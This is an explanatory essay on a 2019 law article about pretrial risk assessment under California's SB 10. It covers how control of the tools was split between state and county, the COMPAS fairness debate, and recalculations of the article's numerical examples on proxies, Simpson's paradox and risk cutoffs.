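# "The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment" (2019) by Alicia Solow-Niederman, YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck

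## What is pretrial risk assessment, and what dispute did the article enter?

*The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* is a 2019 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* by Alicia Solow-Niederman, a legal scholar, and two computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck. It examines the statistical formulas that courts consult when they decide who stays in jail before trial. Its example is SB 10, a law that California passed in August 2018 to replace money bail with a system built on such formulas. The authors argue that it is not enough to ask whether a formula is fair or biased. A statute determines who may choose, adjust and check the formula, and how that power is divided between the state and the county. They argue that those choices limit how fair the formula can be in use.

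### The decision before trial

After an arrest, a court must decide where the accused person waits for the case to end. It can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug testing, or keep the person in jail. American courts have often required money bail, a sum the person puts up to get out of jail and forfeits by failing to return. In California, the vast majority of people released on bail rely on a commercial bond instead of putting up the whole sum themselves, and a bail agent charges them a fee for it. That finding comes from the Pretrial Detention Reform Workgroup (2017), a panel of eleven judges and one court executive set up by the state's Chief Justice. The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California gave the state's median bail as $50,000. The workgroup put the number of unsentenced people in California's jails at 46,000, or 64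 percent of everyone held there. That figure includes people awaiting sentencing and people no judge would release on any bail, so it is an upper limit on how many were in jail because they couldn't afford bail.

A pretrial risk assessment tool offers a different basis for the decision. It is a statistical formula that takes facts about a person, typically age, past convictions and past failures to appear, and returns a score for how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. A score of 30 percent means that about three in ten people with similar facts in the data behind the formula missed court or were arrested again, but it can't be used to tell which three. For the score to guide a decision, someone must first decide what counts as low, medium or high risk and what a court should do at each level.

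Courts made such forecasts long before they had formulas. A judge or probation officer read the file, perhaps met the accused, and formed an impression, which the literature calls clinical judgment. Actuarial tools replace this judgment with a checklist. Researchers study the records of past defendants, find which facts tended to accompany missed court dates or new arrests, and assign points to each fact. An officer then adds up the points that apply to a defendant. Studies have repeatedly found that such checklists predict better than unaided professional judgment.

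The newer tools let a computer choose the points. In logistic regression, about the simplest method that goes by the name of machine learning, the formula is

log(P/(1−P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here P is the probability of a missed court date or new arrest, and each x is a fact about the person, such as the number of past failures to appear. The b's are weights, which the computer sets so that the formula fits past outcomes as closely as possible. One could round off the weights and print them as a checklist, so machine learning is closer to the older actuarial tools than the change of name suggests. When *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) surveyed the field, there was still dispute over how much the more elaborate methods improve on the old ones.

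Judges also gained authority to consider whether the accused was likely to endanger the public. Until the 1960s, the only stated purpose of bail was to bring the accused back to court, although the workgroup recounts that commentators suspected judges of setting high sums to hold people they thought dangerous. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1966 stayed close to that purpose, letting judges weigh danger to the public only in capital cases or when the person was awaiting sentence or appeal. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 removed that limit and let federal judges jail people before trial when no condition of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. The Supreme Court upheld such detention in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) for people charged with serious felonies, after a full hearing. By 1999, at least 44 states had made public safety a consideration.

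It matters a good deal whether a risk tool predicts that someone will miss court or that they will commit a crime. Attendance on a given day is a narrow thing to predict, and a text-message reminder may change it. Crime is much broader, and the data measure it only through arrests or charges, which depend on the police and prosecutors as well as on the person.

### How California passed SB 10 and then suspended it

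In October 2017 the workgroup recommended that California replace money bail with a system based on assessed risk. It argued that bail made liberty depend on a person's means instead of the likelihood of future crime, and worsened racial disparities. The workgroup cited a study by the Public Policy Institute of California in which 33.7 percent of African Americans and 38 percent of Latinos were released before trial, compared with 48.9 percent of whites. The gap shrank to less than two percentage points once the researchers accounted for the offence, the booking status, and the month and county of booking. This suggests that much of the disparity was tied to what people were booked for and where, though charging and booking can themselves be racially biased.

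Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye endorsed the recommendations, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) expected them to be the framework for a new law. The recommendations included a validated risk tool (one whose predictions researchers have checked against what people actually did), pretrial services in every county, and wider use of preventive detention (jailing people before trial because no condition of release would make them safe enough to release).

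State senator Bob Hertzberg had already introduced a bill, SB 10, in December 2016. An analysis by the Senate Committee on Public Safety (2017) lists nine organisations as its source, starting with the ACLU of California. In August 2018 Hertzberg unveiled a heavily amended version. On 16 August the ACLU of California withdrew its sponsorship and declared itself neutral, saying that the bill lacked strong enough due process, support for independent pretrial agencies, and the data collection outsiders would need to find racial bias. Four days later it came out against the bill, objecting that SB 10 could not guarantee a substantial fall in pretrial detention and that it rested on "an overly broad presumption of preventative detention." Another of the original nine, the community group Silicon Valley De-Bug, warned in its *Letter of Opposition to California's False Bail Reform Bill* that the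 law might keep more people in jail than the system it replaced.

The Act's wording supports at least part of this worry. Hiltachk's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018), the filing that opened the campaign against the law, reproduces it in full. The Act defines "risk" as the likelihood of missing court *or* of committing a new crime, so one word covers two forecasts that bail law had once kept separate. A high-risk label barred release before arraignment, the first court hearing. Later, a finding of high risk to public safety, combined with another fact such as being on probation when arrested, created a presumption that no condition of release would be safe enough. The defendant could rebut this presumption, and the judge still needed clear and convincing evidence to order detention. It is impossible to tell from the text whether jail populations would have risen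 or fallen under these rules, because that depends on how many people the tool would have labelled high risk.

The bail industry had its own reason to object, since the law would have ended its business in California. Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10 on 28 August 2018, and Thomas Hiltachk, a lawyer, filed for a referendum the next day. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Bail bond industry moves to block sweeping California law* (2018) that the industry's committee collected 576,745 signatures in a little over two months. It needed 365,880 valid ones, according to the California Secretary of State's *New Referendum Qualified for California's November 2020 Ballot* (2019). The referendum qualified on 16 January 2019, which automatically put the law on hold. CBS News reported that the law had been due to take effect that October. It never did, because voters rejected it in 2020.

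The tools stayed in use despite the hold. As many as 49 of California's 58 counties were already using them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s historic overhaul of cash bail is now on hold* (2019).

### The COMPAS dispute

By then researchers had been arguing for almost three years about what it means for such a tool to be fair. The argument began with COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the software was biased against black defendants.

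The case rested on two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among those who did. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above 4 as high risk and any new arrest within two years as reoffending. It reported a false positive rate of 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, and a false negative rate of 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, black defendants were therefore nearly twice as likely to have been labelled high risk.

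Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias and appealed to a different measure, predictive parity. A tool meets it when the people it labels high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. This rate, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white ones in ProPublica's own tables. A judge could therefore read a "high risk" label in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

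Both descriptions of COMPAS were accurate, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could be. Within any group, four quantities obey this identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who prove risky, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who prove risky. The identity follows from these definitions. The number of people rightly labelled high risk is 1−FNR times the number who prove risky. Multiplying that by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the number wrongly labelled high risk, and dividing the result by the number who do not prove risky gives FPR.

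Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the figures Chouldechova gives for black and white defendants in the Broward data. Suppose also that a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups.

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and carry the high-risk label | 306 | 234 |
| Everyone with the high-risk label | 510 | 390 |
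| High-risk label, but do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 204/490 = 42% | 156/610 = 26% |

People labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both, yet a person who would not reoffend is far more likely to be labelled high risk in the first group. Unless prediction is perfect, no adjustment can remove this imbalance while the base rates differ and PPV stays equal. Equalising the error rates instead would make PPV differ. With a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups, 68 percent of the people labelled high risk would reoffend in the first group and 56 percent in the second.

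However, the identity is not a complete defense of COMPAS, because it makes some imbalance unavoidable but does not determine its size. With ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates would by itself make the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also caught a larger share of black reoffenders than white ones (72 percent against 52), which raised the ratio, and its somewhat higher PPV for black defendants offset part of that increase.

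*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts PPV, and presumably the base rates of 51 and 39 percent, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A harder problem is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is a difference in policing, and a tool can satisfy predictive parity while reproducing that difference in its scores. The Broward figures are also an imperfect guide to pretrial decisions, because they cover two years, whereas SB 10 was concerned with the time before a case ends, and because ProPublica did not analyse the separate COMPAS score for failure to appear.

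Two related measures are calibration and demographic parity. Calibration applies to the scores before they are divided into labels. For example, 80 percent of people given a score of 0.8 should turn out to be risky. Chouldechova uses a looser version, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same likelihood in every group, and notes that a score can meet this requirement and still fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff. Demographic parity requires that every group be detained, or labelled high risk, at the same rate. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting crime because it ignores any difference in base rates. It might be easier to justify for someone who thinks those differences mostly reflect unequal policing.

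Mathematics cannot determine which of these measures to use. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and warned that a tool's effects depend on how and where people use it. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, later read the impossibility result as a conflict between notions of equality. But calling the choice social leaves open who gets to make it, and Solow-Niederman and the two computer scientists saw this gap. They wrote that research tended to focus on "fairness, accountability, and transparency within algorithmic tools" and seldom on the institutions around them. That is a fair description of the COMPAS literature, although campaigners had already addressed institutions when the ACLU demanded independent agencies and open data. SB 10, for example, required every approved tool to "minimize bias" but did not define bias,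 so some public body would have had to decide whether it meant equal error rates, predictive parity or something else.

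## How did SB 10 divide control of the tool between state and county?

SB 10 put no single body in charge of the tool. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for all of California's courts, would have decided which tools were acceptable. The superior court, the trial court in each of the 58 counties, would have picked one of them. A separate state panel would have decided which scores counted as low, medium or high risk. The Act, which Hiltachk attached to the referendum filing, divides the work like this:

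| Decision | Who makes it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the approved tools | Judicial Council | State |
| Choose a tool from the list | Superior court | County |
| Set the cutoffs for low, medium and high risk | Panel of four experts and three judicial officers | State |
| Score each arrested person | Pretrial Assessment Services | County |
| Set release rules for low and high risk | The Act itself | State |
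| Set release rules for medium risk | Superior court, within limits set by the Council | Mostly county |
| Decide at arraignment and afterwards | Judge | Individual case |

Pretrial Assessment Services were the staff who would score arrested people and report to the judge. The court could employ them directly or contract with a local public agency, but not with the agency mainly responsible for arrests, which presumably ruled out the sheriff.

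The Chief Justice would have appointed all seven members of the panel, including at least one expert on bias in risk tools. The Chief Justice also chairs the Judicial Council, so the judiciary would have held almost all of the state's share of control. The Act gave the panel little guidance on where to set the cutoffs. It defined high risk as a "significant" level of risk, medium as "moderate" and low as "minimal".

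Those cutoffs could determine whether someone was eligible for release before arraignment. In *Improving the California Bail Reform Act*, Gerchick, Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a tool used in California that has separate seven-point scales for missing court and new violent crime. They imagine a 25-year-old arrested on a drug charge, with two earlier drug convictions and two missed court dates, who scores 5 for missing court and 1 for violent crime. Under SB 10, a significant risk of either kind was enough for the high-risk label. If the panel had counted a 5 as high, the person would have stayed in jail until arraignment, and not even a judge could have ordered release sooner. If the panel had counted it as medium, the county's own rule would have applied.

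Someone with a low risk of both kinds would generally have been released within 24 hours of booking, without seeing a judge. But a long list of exceptions would have kept some low-risk people in jail, including anyone arrested for a violent felony or while awaiting trial on another charge. SB 10 required each superior court to write a local rule for medium-risk people. The rule could add exceptions to the state's list, but it could not exclude every medium-risk person from early release.

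At arraignment, the judge had to release the defendant unless the prosecutor asked for detention. If the prosecutor did, the judge had to give "significant weight" to the assessment when deciding whether to hold the defendant for the few days until a hearing. At the hearing, the assessment was one of several factors the judge could consider, though a high-risk finding could still help create a presumption of danger. The cutoffs were therefore most binding in the first day or two after arrest.

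### How the bill changed

An earlier draft of SB 10 gave the state more control. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Bail* (2017), the March 2017 version would have had an agency, not yet named in the bill, pick a tool for the counties. Counties that already had tools could keep them if the tools met the bill's requirements, so the bill did not strictly impose a single tool, though it might have come close in practice. In *Senate Bill 10 (Hertzberg), as amended March 27, 2017* (2017), a letter to the state Assembly, the Judicial Council of California's director of governmental affairs wrote that only one existing tool appeared to qualify, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's Public Safety Assessment.

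The Council's main complaint about the tool was that the bill fixed some of its criteria and prohibited others. Researchers have to show that a tool's facts and weights predict risk in a particular population, and a legislature that chooses them beforehand may exclude the ones that do. The Council also wanted to move many details of judges' decisions from the statute into court rules, which are easier to revise.

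In *SB 10 (Hertzberg)* (2017), the California State Association of Counties objected to the requirement that each county set up a pretrial services agency. Some counties ran these services through the sheriff and others through the probation department, and the association said a new agency could cost tens of millions of dollars.

By August 2018, the bill had dropped the unnamed agency and given its job to the courts, and the Council now supported it. The letters don't quite show that the objections of 2017 led to the agency's removal. The Council had not objected to an agency choosing the tool, and the counties were complaining about the agencies they would have to set up themselves. The Council did say that the amended bill carried out the recommendations of the Chief Justice's workgroup. That workgroup was made up almost entirely of judges, so a system run by courts is roughly what one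 would expect it to favor.

The redrafting also removed part of a definition of fairness, which had required tools to be "equally accurate" across genders and forbidden them to use gender. Gerchick and colleagues pointed out that these two rules could conflict. Among people in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7, about 50 percent of women reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. A tool that ignores gender can overstate the risk that women pose, so the researchers recommended letting tools use gender where equal accuracy required it. The enacted definition of a validated tool contains neither rule, only a duty to "minimize bias", which it does not define.

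### Algorithmic federalism

Solow-Niederman and colleagues see a conflict in this arrangement. Lawyers tend to treat a principle such as fairness as having one meaning everywhere, and SB 10 called for accurate and reliable tools in every county. But tools need to be validated locally, because a formula that predicts well in Los Angeles may predict badly in a mountain county where people live hours from the courthouse. SB 10 allowed for this by requiring the Council to make rules about validating tools "on local populations".

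Suppose that people who score 5 on an approved tool miss court or face a new arrest 20 percent of the time in one county and 35 percent of the time in another. If both counties treat a 5 as high risk, people with the same record get the same label, but the label covers much less risky people in the first county. If the first county raises its cutoff, "high risk" means roughly the same thing in both places, but people with identical records may be treated differently in different counties. Both approaches reflect recognisable ideas of equal treatment, and SB 10 does not specify which to use. "The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment" argues that when a statute leaves this choice open, it is made by accident. Under SB 10, the panel would have made it when setting cutoffs, or a superior court when picking a tool, perhaps without either seeing it as a decision about fairness.

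The authors call such a system algorithmic federalism, meaning that a central body sets policy for an algorithm, and local bodies adapt it to their own conditions and do much of the work of implementing it. The name is an analogy. Federalism usually means that a national government shares power with states that have their own authority, but California's counties have no such independence, and its superior courts belong to the state judiciary. The Judicial Council could have narrowed much of the local freedom in SB 10 just by writing a stricter court rule.

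SB 10 required the Council to define validation, to address how often counties needed to repeat it, and to deal with bias in the tools. A defender of the law could argue that good rules on these points might have resolved the conflict deliberately, and that a legislature doesn't necessarily settle a hard technical question by accident when it delegates it to a specialised body.

Solow-Niederman planned to develop the idea further in a paper called *Algorithmic Localism*. Solow-Niederman's CV, which includes work due out in 2026, lists nothing under that title. It lists a May 2022 conference talk, *Federalism and the Automated State*, but no publication of that name.

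### The draft court rules

The Council's Criminal Law Advisory Committee drafted only two rules before the referendum put the law on hold in January 2019. It chose the topics it considered most urgent. Rule 4.10 covered how courts should use the scores, and rule 4.40 covered what limits to put on local rules for medium-risk people. The committee released both for comment in the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018) and proposed that they take effect in March 2019. It left validation and bias for later.

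Rule 4.10 required judges to give the score "significant weight" but barred them from detaining or releasing anyone on the score alone, unless the Act required it. Judges also had to consider whether the tool's maker kept its weighting secret, whether research had raised questions about unfair treatment by race, ethnicity, gender or income, and whether anyone had validated the tool on a relevant population.

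Human Rights Watch (2018), in *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules*, replied that the Council should not approve tools with these flaws. Koepke, in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, said the same about validation on behalf of a coalition of civil rights and technology groups. Koepke also pointed out that research will raise questions about unfair treatment for every tool, because predictive parity and equal error rates conflict, and that the rule gave judges no way to tell which of these questions mattered.

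I think this is the best evidence for the paper's thesis, because the committee left individual judges to answer a question about fairness that the state could have answered once.

 Two judges in the same courthouse could have given different answers about the same tool.

The phrase "significant weight" also left room for variation. Koepke observed that "significant" can mean anything from noticeable to very important. Human Rights Watch added that in some places with risk tools, judges often overrode recommendations to release people but consistently followed recommendations to detain them. If California's judges had done the same, a vague rule would mostly have increased the number of people in jail.

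Rule 4.40 was firmer. A court that wanted to add exceptions for medium-risk people could not base them on a factor the tool already used, and it had to consider whether they would widen racial disparities in detention. It also had to review its local rule every year and report the findings to the Council. Still, the rule prohibited only exceptions that excluded "all or nearly all" medium-risk people, so a county could apparently exclude most of them. Human Rights Watch objected to this too. It also complained that the rules did not define low, medium and high risk, but this objection is weaker because the Act told the panel to set those levels.

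### Legal reading and invented populations

Solow-Niederman, then a fellow at UCLA's law school, and Van den Broeck presented the article at a workshop there in March 2019, seven months after SB 10 passed. On 12 April, Kristian Lum led a discussion of it at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. The conference version had a broader title, *The Institutional Life of Algorithms* (2019). The Berkeley journal then published the article as an invited symposium essay.

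The authors first read the statute to identify who controls a particular choice. They then invent a small population and work out what could happen to it under that division of control. They do this for proxies (permitted facts that partly reveal a protected trait such as race), Simpson's paradox (a pattern that holds in every county but vanishes or reverses statewide), and the cutoffs that turn scores into labels.

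One invented example is enough to disprove the claim that a tool that is fair in every county must be fair across the state. But it can't show how often that claim fails, or how large the unfairness is when it does. To measure that, researchers would need records of real defendants, including their race, score, release decision and what happened next. Gerchick and colleagues had asked the legislature to make counties report almost exactly these data.

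SB 10 required much less. Courts had to report how many released people missed court or faced new charges, but the Act's minimum requirements did not include breaking those numbers down by risk level or race. Unless the Council demanded more, nobody could have used these reports to check whether people rated high-risk missed court or faced new charges more often than people rated low-risk.

The examples also depend on two assumptions that SB 10 left unclear. One is that the cutoffs are the same throughout the state. The Act required the panel to base risk levels on "the scores or levels provided by the instrument", which suggests one set of cutoffs for each tool, but it did not forbid different cutoffs for different counties. The Act also left unclear what uniform cutoffs would mean when counties use different tools. A 5 on a seven-point scale and a 5 on a ten-point scale may represent very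 different risks, so the panel might have tried to match the tools by how often people at each score missed court or committed new crimes.

The authors also assume that a county may adjust a tool from the approved list, for example by changing its weights. The text of SB 10 gives this assumption less support. The bill let a superior court select a tool and anticipated local validation, but it did not specify what the court should do if the tool predicted poorly in its county. The court might have been free to adjust the weights, or it might only have been able to switch to another tool on the list. In the second case, if none of the approved tools suited a county's population, the county would have had to ask the Council to approve a new one.

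## Do the article's three numerical examples hold up?

### Education as a proxy for race

The article's first example depends on counties being free to adjust a tool. In an invented state called Idem, three counties each have their own rule about using a defendant's race and education, which can act as a proxy for race. The table gives what share of defendants without a diploma each county detains.

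| | County A | County B | County C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Race and education barred | Education allowed | Race used to reach demographic parity |
| Black defendants without a diploma | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| White defendants without a diploma | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

County A can't tell its defendants apart, so it detains half of them. County B treats a missing diploma as a sign of risk and ignores race, but Black defendants in Idem lack diplomas more often, so the rule detains a larger share of them. County C equalizes the overall detention rates of the two races by detaining white defendants without diplomas far more often than Black defendants without diplomas.

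Recalculating the overall rates shows that County B's proxy doubles the racial gap, although the county never considers race. It detains 46 percent of white defendants and 54 percent of Black defendants, a difference of eight percentage points, while the shares who are truly risky are 48 and 52 percent, a difference of four. One population that fits these rates has 40 percent of white defendants and 60 percent of Black defendants without a diploma, with County B detaining 70 percent of people without a diploma and 30 percent of people with one. The white detention rate is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, and the Black rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

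The arithmetic holds up. County A ignores both race and its proxy, County B ignores only race, and County C equalizes the results. Each county could say that it was meeting SB 10's duty to "minimize bias", which does not rule out any of these approaches.

The example is less convincing as a description of how a tool works. County B detains 70 percent of a group of people about whom it has identical information. A formula with a cutoff can't do that, because it gives the same label to everyone with the same facts. In the population above, a cutoff of 0.5 would lead County B to detain everyone without a diploma and nobody with one, which means 40 percent of white defendants and 60 percent of Black defendants. The detention gap would be 20 points instead of eight, so the example understates the problem in this respect. But real tools also use facts such as past convictions and missed court dates,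 and adding education to those would probably change a score much less than it does in Idem.

Education was also probably not an input to the tools California used. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on these formulas, lists education among the facts that risk tools may weigh. But it also says that the Public Safety Assessment uses only existing records and no questionnaire, which makes education an unlikely input. Two other tools used in California, the ORAS-PAT from Ohio and the VPRAI from Virginia, appear to score employment but not education. Employment could serve as a proxy in much the same way, so the example would still work if employment replaced education, although its numbers would have to change.

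A legislature can settle some of this itself. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite an Illinois statute that bars the statewide tool from discriminating by race, gender, educational level, socioeconomic status or neighborhood. A county would at least know from this list that education needs attention, though "discriminate" is still open to interpretation. Banning every proxy would be harder because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, nearly every fact that helps a formula predict is at least partly correlated with membership of a protected group.

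### When the counties and the total disagree

The second example illustrates Simpson's paradox with real data on how many white and Asian residents of seven California counties hold a degree. The white rate is higher in every county, but when the authors combine the counties, the Asian rate is higher, at 47 percent compared with 44 percent.

The reversal comes from where people live. San Mateo County has 62 percent of the Asian residents in the data but only 30 percent of the white ones, so its rates count about twice as much in the Asian total. A simplified version with invented rates shows the mechanism. Suppose that 60 percent of white residents and 55 percent of Asian residents hold degrees in San Mateo, and that the rates are 37 and 34 percent in the other six counties taken together. The totals are then

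White: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.37 = 0.44

Asian: 0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.34 = 0.47

If Asian residents were spread across the counties in the same way as white residents, their total would drop to 40 percent and the reversal would disappear.

If a tool lowered a person's score for having a degree, a state body looking at the combined data would conclude that the tool slightly favors Asian defendants, while each county would conclude that it favors white ones. Both would be right about their own data. The state's figure is relevant to how many people of each race benefit in total, while a county's figure is relevant to how people in the same jail fare against each other. So if a law asks for less bias without naming the level at which to measure it, two honest auditors can reach opposite conclusions.

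I would put much less weight on the individual county figures. The largest gap is in Tuolumne, which has about 300 Asian residents, so 30 more people with degrees would raise the Asian rate there by ten percentage points. Presumably only a handful of those 300 are arrested in a given year, far too few to test a tool on. The data also cover residents, not defendants, and people who get arrested may differ from their neighbours in education. Finally, the example includes only seven of California's counties. It shows that such a reversal can occur in real places, but not that one would have affected SB 10.

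Kentucky, which adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, offers better evidence that totals can hide what happens locally. The Appeal describes an analysis by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that racial disparities in pretrial release grew afterwards, mainly because judges in largely white rural areas increased their release rates more than judges in more diverse areas did. This example involves real defendants, though it is not a full Simpson's paradox because nothing reverses. Someone who checked each county separately could have missed much of the growing gap.

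### One cutoff for two groups

The third example concerns thresholding, the step that turns scores into labels. Two groups receive scores from the same calibrated tool, so a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of being risky in either group. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average is 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Everyone above 0.7 is labeled high-risk.

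Calibration makes it possible to work out the false positive rate from the scores alone. A person with score s has a probability of 1 − s of not being risky. Adding up 1 − s for everyone above the cutoff gives the expected number of people wrongly labelled, and adding it up for the whole group gives the expected number who are not risky. Hence

FPR = (sum of 1 − s over scores above the cutoff) / (sum of 1 − s over everyone)

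The figures below were recalculated with this formula. In the last three rows, each group has its own cutoff, chosen to bring the two false positive rates close together.

| | Average score 0.5 | Average score 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Single cutoff of 0.7** | | |
| Labelled high risk | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Share of those labelled who prove risky | 74% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 1.2% | 9.8% |
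| **Cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.74** | | |
| Labelled high risk | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Share of those labelled who prove risky | 69% | 79% |
| False positive rate | 4.1% | 4.3% |

With a single cutoff, the false positive rate is about eight times as high in the group with the higher average risk, which the article rounds to ten. The exact multiple hardly matters, but the difference in average risk that produces it is strikingly small. This is a very clean example of the COMPAS dispute, since predictive parity is nearly satisfied while the error rates are far apart.

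The article's variation on this example is weaker. Both groups now average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.2 in one and 0.05 in the other. With the cutoff still at 0.7, 81 percent of the people labelled high risk prove risky in the group with widely spread scores, compared with 71 percent in the group with narrowly spread scores. The article presents the lower figure as a harm to the minority. On recalculation, however, 15.9 percent of the widely spread group receive the label, but only 0.003 percent of the narrowly spread group do, or about three people in 100,000, so it is hard to see how the label harms that group as a whole.

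A lower cutoff would support the article's point better. At 0.4, the tool would label 98 percent of the narrowly spread group high risk and 69 percent of the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why such a difference in spread might arise. When a tool's inputs are weak predictors of risk within a group, its members' scores cluster around the group's average. A tool whose inputs predict poorly for a minority will then label almost all of its members the same way, which helps them if their average falls below the cutoff and hurts them if it falls above.

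Courts also use these tools with cutoffs far below 0.7. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 percent of people in the highest risk category of the federal courts' tool face a new charge while on release. If SB 10's panel had reserved the high-risk label for people with at least a 70 percent chance of a new arrest, it might have labelled hardly anyone.

### Do unequal error rates show that a tool is unfair?

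The article cites the most serious objection to its third example. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single cutoff is a fair rule because it treats people of equal risk equally. They derive the cutoff by weighing the benefit of preventing a crime against the harm of detaining someone. If the benefit is twice the harm, detention is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of committing a crime, whatever their race. Error rates will still differ between groups whenever their distributions of risk differ. In their view, that difference reflects the shapes of the distributions and is weak evidence about whether the decisions were fair.

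This problem is called infra-marginality. Discrimination is usually a question about the margin, such as whether a Black defendant and a white defendant who both score just above the cutoff receive the same treatment. But a false positive rate averages over everyone who would not have been risky, including people nowhere near the cutoff, so it can change when nobody's treatment has. Suppose the higher-risk group in the article's example has 1,000 members, of whom 400 are not risky, and 39 of those 400 are labelled high risk. Prosecutors then begin charging low-level drug offences, which adds 400 people to the group, none of them risky or labelled high risk. The false positive rate falls from 9.8 to 4.9 percent, although nobody in the original group is treated differently. The scenario comes from Corbett-Davies and Goel, but the numbers are recalculated.

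They also show that a worse tool can look fairer. Using the Broward County data, they predicted arrests for violent offences, then blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging people of high and low risk together. The false positive rates became equal only once the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guessing. Given a Black defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the blurred scores ranked the reoffender higher 57 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the original scores. Who was detained under the blurred scores therefore depended largely on chance.

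I think this objection shows that we can't simply infer from unequal error rates that a tool is unfair. It is less clear that equalising the rates must involve a large sacrifice. In the article's example, with 1,000 people in each group, the separate cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.74 label 148 people high risk, of whom about 110 prove risky. A single cutoff just above 0.71 would also label 148 people high risk, of whom about 112 would prove risky. By this recalculation, equalising the error rates means missing about two more risky people among 2,000 defendants. The larger sacrifice is in equal treatment, because 59 people in the lower-risk group would receive the high-risk label while people with identical scores in the other group would not.

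In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, law professor Hellman (2020) accepts much of the objection but still thinks error rates matter. Hellman separates belief from action. Predictive parity concerns how much a judge should believe a score. How the judge should act on it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is why a criminal conviction requires more certainty than a civil judgment. Fairness between groups then requires the same balance between false positives and false negatives for each group. If wrongful detention appears to have been given much less weight for Black defendants than for white defendants in a tool's design, something may be wrong.

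Hellman concedes that the published error rates can't prove this, for the same reason that Corbett-Davies and Goel give. But a large imbalance is a reason to examine the data more closely. Arrest records may overstate the risk of a heavily policed group. Accurate records may also carry an earlier wrong forward, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Her example is close to the article's own. If Black defendants more often left school early because their schools were worse, scoring education means treating them worse now because of that past unfairness.

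This reply works better for real tools than for the article's invented groups. The authors assume perfect calibration, which rules out measurement error, so the eightfold gap in false positives shows only that the groups' averages differ. The gap could still reflect compounding injustice, but we can't tell without knowing why one group averages 0.6, and the groups are invented, so they have no history that would explain it.

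Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used causal methods to study COMPAS and concluded that the rearrest data contain racial bias and that models like COMPAS make it worse. If the records of who "reoffended" are biased, a fairness adjustment that appears to reduce accuracy may only be making the scores match flawed records less closely. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that an adjusted tool can be both fairer and better at predicting violent crime.

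The two sides partly agree about the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn that arrests can overstate the risk that minorities pose, and note that developers often use violent offences because those records seem less distorted. The two sides disagree about what to do with the disparity that remains. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai see no good evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and observe that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. That is a strong reason to doubt the measured cost of fairness, but it also makes it hard to confirm that an adjusted score is closer to the truth. A county checking its tool against local arrests would have the same problem.

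### Could a county use different cutoffs for different races?

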